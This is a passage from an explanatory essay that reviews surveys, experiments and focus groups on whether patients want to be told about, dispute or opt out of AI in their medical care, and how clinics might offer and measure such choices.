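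Wording matters within Pew's survey too. Asked whether they were open to AI making a diagnosis, 47% of respondents said yes if a human did a final review, and another 3% said yes even without one. So half were open to AI diagnosis, though far fewer were comfortable with AI in their own care. A hospital could quote the 56% figure to support introducing a recommender, while a patient group could quote the 30% figure to oppose it.

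Surveys differ on whether public attitudes toward AI in health care are improving. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports from the Gallup survey that patients are becoming more comfortable. But the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Public Comfort with AI in Health Care Falls, Ohio State Survey Finds*. Pew found little overall change since 2022 in whether people expect AI to improve patients' health.

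A choice experiment avoids some of these problems because people have to weigh one feature against another. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two visits that differed in several ways. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and 11 points more likely if the AI had FDA approval. They were 33 points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner.

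People therefore care about a human presence, but also a lot about whether the software is good. They were less sensitive to its training data. An AI trained mostly on wealthy white men was no less popular than one described without any mention of its training data. All the visits involved AI, so the experiment can't show who would have preferred to avoid it. The findings also may not apply to a choice between surgery and exercise, which doesn't have a correct answer in the way that a rash has a correct diagnosis.

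None of these results shows that a doctor's oversight works. People who accept AI only if a doctor can override it presumably expect the doctor to notice when it is wrong. In the experiments described earlier, physicians stopped most extreme doses but missed errors that were visible only across many patients. If that happens in practice, patients are getting only part of the safeguard that the 56% support. Clinicians may also lack preparation, since 89% of those Gallup surveyed had used AI for work in the past year and 20% had received any formal training in it.

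### Disputing the advice, and needing somewhere else to go

Interviews and focus groups let people explain what they mean by choice, though they can't show how common an opinion is. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 focus groups held with 87 people between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI. They also wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation, dispute it, and correct it if it was wrong. Some had found mistakes in their own medical records and did not want software to learn from them.

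Wanting to correct the software is different from wanting to refuse it. If our knee patient knows that her record lists an operation she never had, she may want the program to run again with the right facts. A list of the facts the program used would help her, but a box marked "no AI" would not.

One participant said that people may not accept the AI's recommendation and that "they might need alternates", which is close to asking for several options. Others feared that insurers would pay only for treatments the AI supported, leaving patients and physicians little to decide. The participants expected doctors to adapt the advice to the individual and to protect patients from the AI's mistakes. Nearly half of them had worked in health care, 93% were white, and none reported that AI had ever affected their own care.

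*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* summarizes a study by Gould and colleagues, who interviewed 20 knee replacement patients. The patients wanted self-determination, saw potential in personal risk information, and thought AI and clinicians should work closely together.

*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a UK pilot survey of 42 people, mainly patients and health professionals, most clearly shows the worry that a right to refuse may mean little in practice. Twenty-seven respondents thought it essential or important that patients with capacity can reject AI. One wanted an equally available alternative, and another asked, "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" A third wondered who would read scans manually once AI reading had become normal and people had lost the skill. A respondent writing as a clinician objected that it is unfair to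 hold clinicians responsible for using a system they have no workable way to avoid.

Poorer patients may have the most doubts about AI and the fewest alternatives, since a wealthy patient who objects to a clinic's software can perhaps pay to go elsewhere. In Pew's survey, 55% of upper-income adults and 25% of lower-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at one center, 82% of patients of high socioeconomic status agreed that AI should be applied to images if it is proven to improve care, compared with 57% of those of low status.

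### Patients and clinicians judge the same tools

*Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 studies of aids meant for patients and clinicians to discuss together. Patients generally found the aids clear and easy to use. Clinicians worried more that the information might be out of date or lead to too much or too little treatment.

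One aid compared the side effects of drug treatment for rectal cancer with the complications of surgery. Patients said it presented the information clearly and helped them understand their condition. A quarter of the surgeons thought it lacked specific information, and surgeons also worried that it would take time and wouldn't suit people who don't speak English. Both groups could be right, because patients can judge whether an aid is readable but usually can't tell whether its numbers are out of date. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an aid is accurate.

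Clinicians' doubts about a decision aid can affect whether they use it. At one academic center, 81% of clinicians routinely used an aid for decisions about statins, but only 28% used a similar aid for diabetes drugs. Clinicians considered the diabetes aid partly irrelevant and not based on evidence.

Patients also had criticisms. Of the people who tried a skin cancer tool, 85% were concerned about its accuracy without a physical examination. Among 21 women who used an aid on preventing breast cancer, nine wanted plainer language and felt that it heavily emphasized preventive drugs. Some stroke patients felt negatively about receiving personal risk estimates at all, so a clinic should probably ask patients before showing them these estimates.

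In one exception to this pattern, oncologists were more satisfied than patients with an aid for women who carry mutations that raise the risk of breast cancer. The review's searches ended in February 2022, before clinicians began using today's language models, and it counts familiar tools such as a surgical risk calculator as AI. Its findings therefore apply more to personalized predictions in general than to patients' reactions to a chatbot's treatment plan.

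### Wanting to be told and wanting a veto

In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of adults called it extremely or very important that providers tell them about using AI. Most wanted to know if AI was used to make a diagnosis (81%) or even to schedule an appointment (56%).

Evidence on whether patients want a veto is less consistent. Pew found that 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. But "more say" could mean anything from a conversation to a right of refusal. TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps* describes a Sacred Heart University poll of 1,500 adults with more direct questions, in which 88% wanted disclosure and 83% thought they should have the right to opt out.

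In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) asked 21 members of patient and family councils, who advise hospitals on patients' behalf, to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Members agreed more strongly that all patients should be informed about AI in their care (average 4.48) than that patients should have the option to opt out (3.33, close to neutral). Giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions averaged 1.38. The members were mostly highly educated and nearly all white, so their lukewarm view of opting out may not be typical.

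Patients give up nothing by telling a pollster that they want an opt-out. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether patients would wait three weeks longer, or travel to another clinic, for a plan made without AI. Support would probably fall, and clinics most need to plan for the patients who still said yes.

Clinicians disagree about whether patients should be told when AI is used in their care. In the interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, 10 of 18 radiologists said that patients should be informed and able to consent, while five saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist reviews the results. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians feared that mandatory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to physicians' administrative work. Patient advocates wanted patients to be notified, especially when AI contributes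 to a diagnosis or treatment plan.

Clinics may lose little goodwill by disclosing their use of AI. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* reports no large drop in satisfaction when patients learned that AI had helped write a message. They preferred the shortest notice, which said that the doctor wrote the message "with the support of automated tools", without using the word AI. That wording may be adequate for a routine message, but it is too vague for a program that influences the choice of treatment.

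Stein and colleagues propose three levels of communication (disclosure, assent and consent), depending on the clinical risk and how much control the patient should have. They also conclude that clinicians who disagree with the AI need not tell patients, because patients have already entrusted them with the final judgment. This goes further than the interviews, in which participants asked for clear protocols for handling such disagreements. It is also poor advice for a preference-sensitive decision. If the software recommends exercise and the surgeon recommends replacement, the disagreement may point to a reasonable alternative that the patient ought to hear about.

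Opinion research can't settle whether patients have a right to refuse AI, which depends on ethical arguments about autonomy, harm and cost. Most people may want something they have no right to, and a right may matter most to the few who would use it. The PEG-AI researchers say their study is not "ethics by opinion poll". Surveys can help answer the legal question of what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Pew's 81% is some evidence that people care about AI in diagnosis, but the test in consent law is whether the information would matter to the decision about treatment, which Pew did not ask.

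### When patients actually have a choice

Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents said a provider had used AI in their care and 46% weren't sure, so most were answering questions about a choice they had never knowingly faced. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, which used an imaginary heart device, acknowledges that results from such scenarios may not apply to real decisions.

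In the 2026 trial of AI Consult in Kenya, 3% of eligible patients declined to take part. Patients were asked whether they would join a study, not whether they wanted the AI switched off, so the 3% is not an opt-out rate for clinical AI.

The way a clinic words the offer could greatly change how many patients decline. *Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan* reports a survey about sharing medical data between institutions. When agreement was the default, 95% consented, between 2.2 and 3.2 times the rate when people had to opt in. This suggests that the same public would refuse 5% of the time when agreement is the default and roughly 57% to 70% of the time when they must opt in. People can also be uneasy without opting out. Nearly half of those given the default of agreement had concerns, and some considered changing hospitals.

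Defaults don't always have this effect. *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* describes a randomized trial of invitations to a remote blood pressure monitoring program. With opt-in wording, 33.9% of patients consented, compared with 37.5% with opt-out wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But monitoring requires patients to do something, and software that reads a record in the background doesn't. Refusing AI is probably more like the Japanese case, which would make the default important.

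In the Ohio State survey, 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional, but only 42% were open to AI as part of their care. At least 9% had therefore used AI this way without being open to it in their care. These responses can be consistent, because someone who asks a chatbot about her knee chooses the tool, sees the answer and can stop using it, whereas a clinic may run its program without her knowledge.

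A clinic could measure refusal fairly by asking patients before it processes their records. The knee clinic might tell each new patient, "Your surgeon can plan your care with or without a program that predicts how surgery would go. Which would you prefer?" Both options would need to have the same waiting time and surgeon, and neither should be ticked in advance. The clinic could then record how many patients chose each option and why, and estimate what it would cost to keep offering both.
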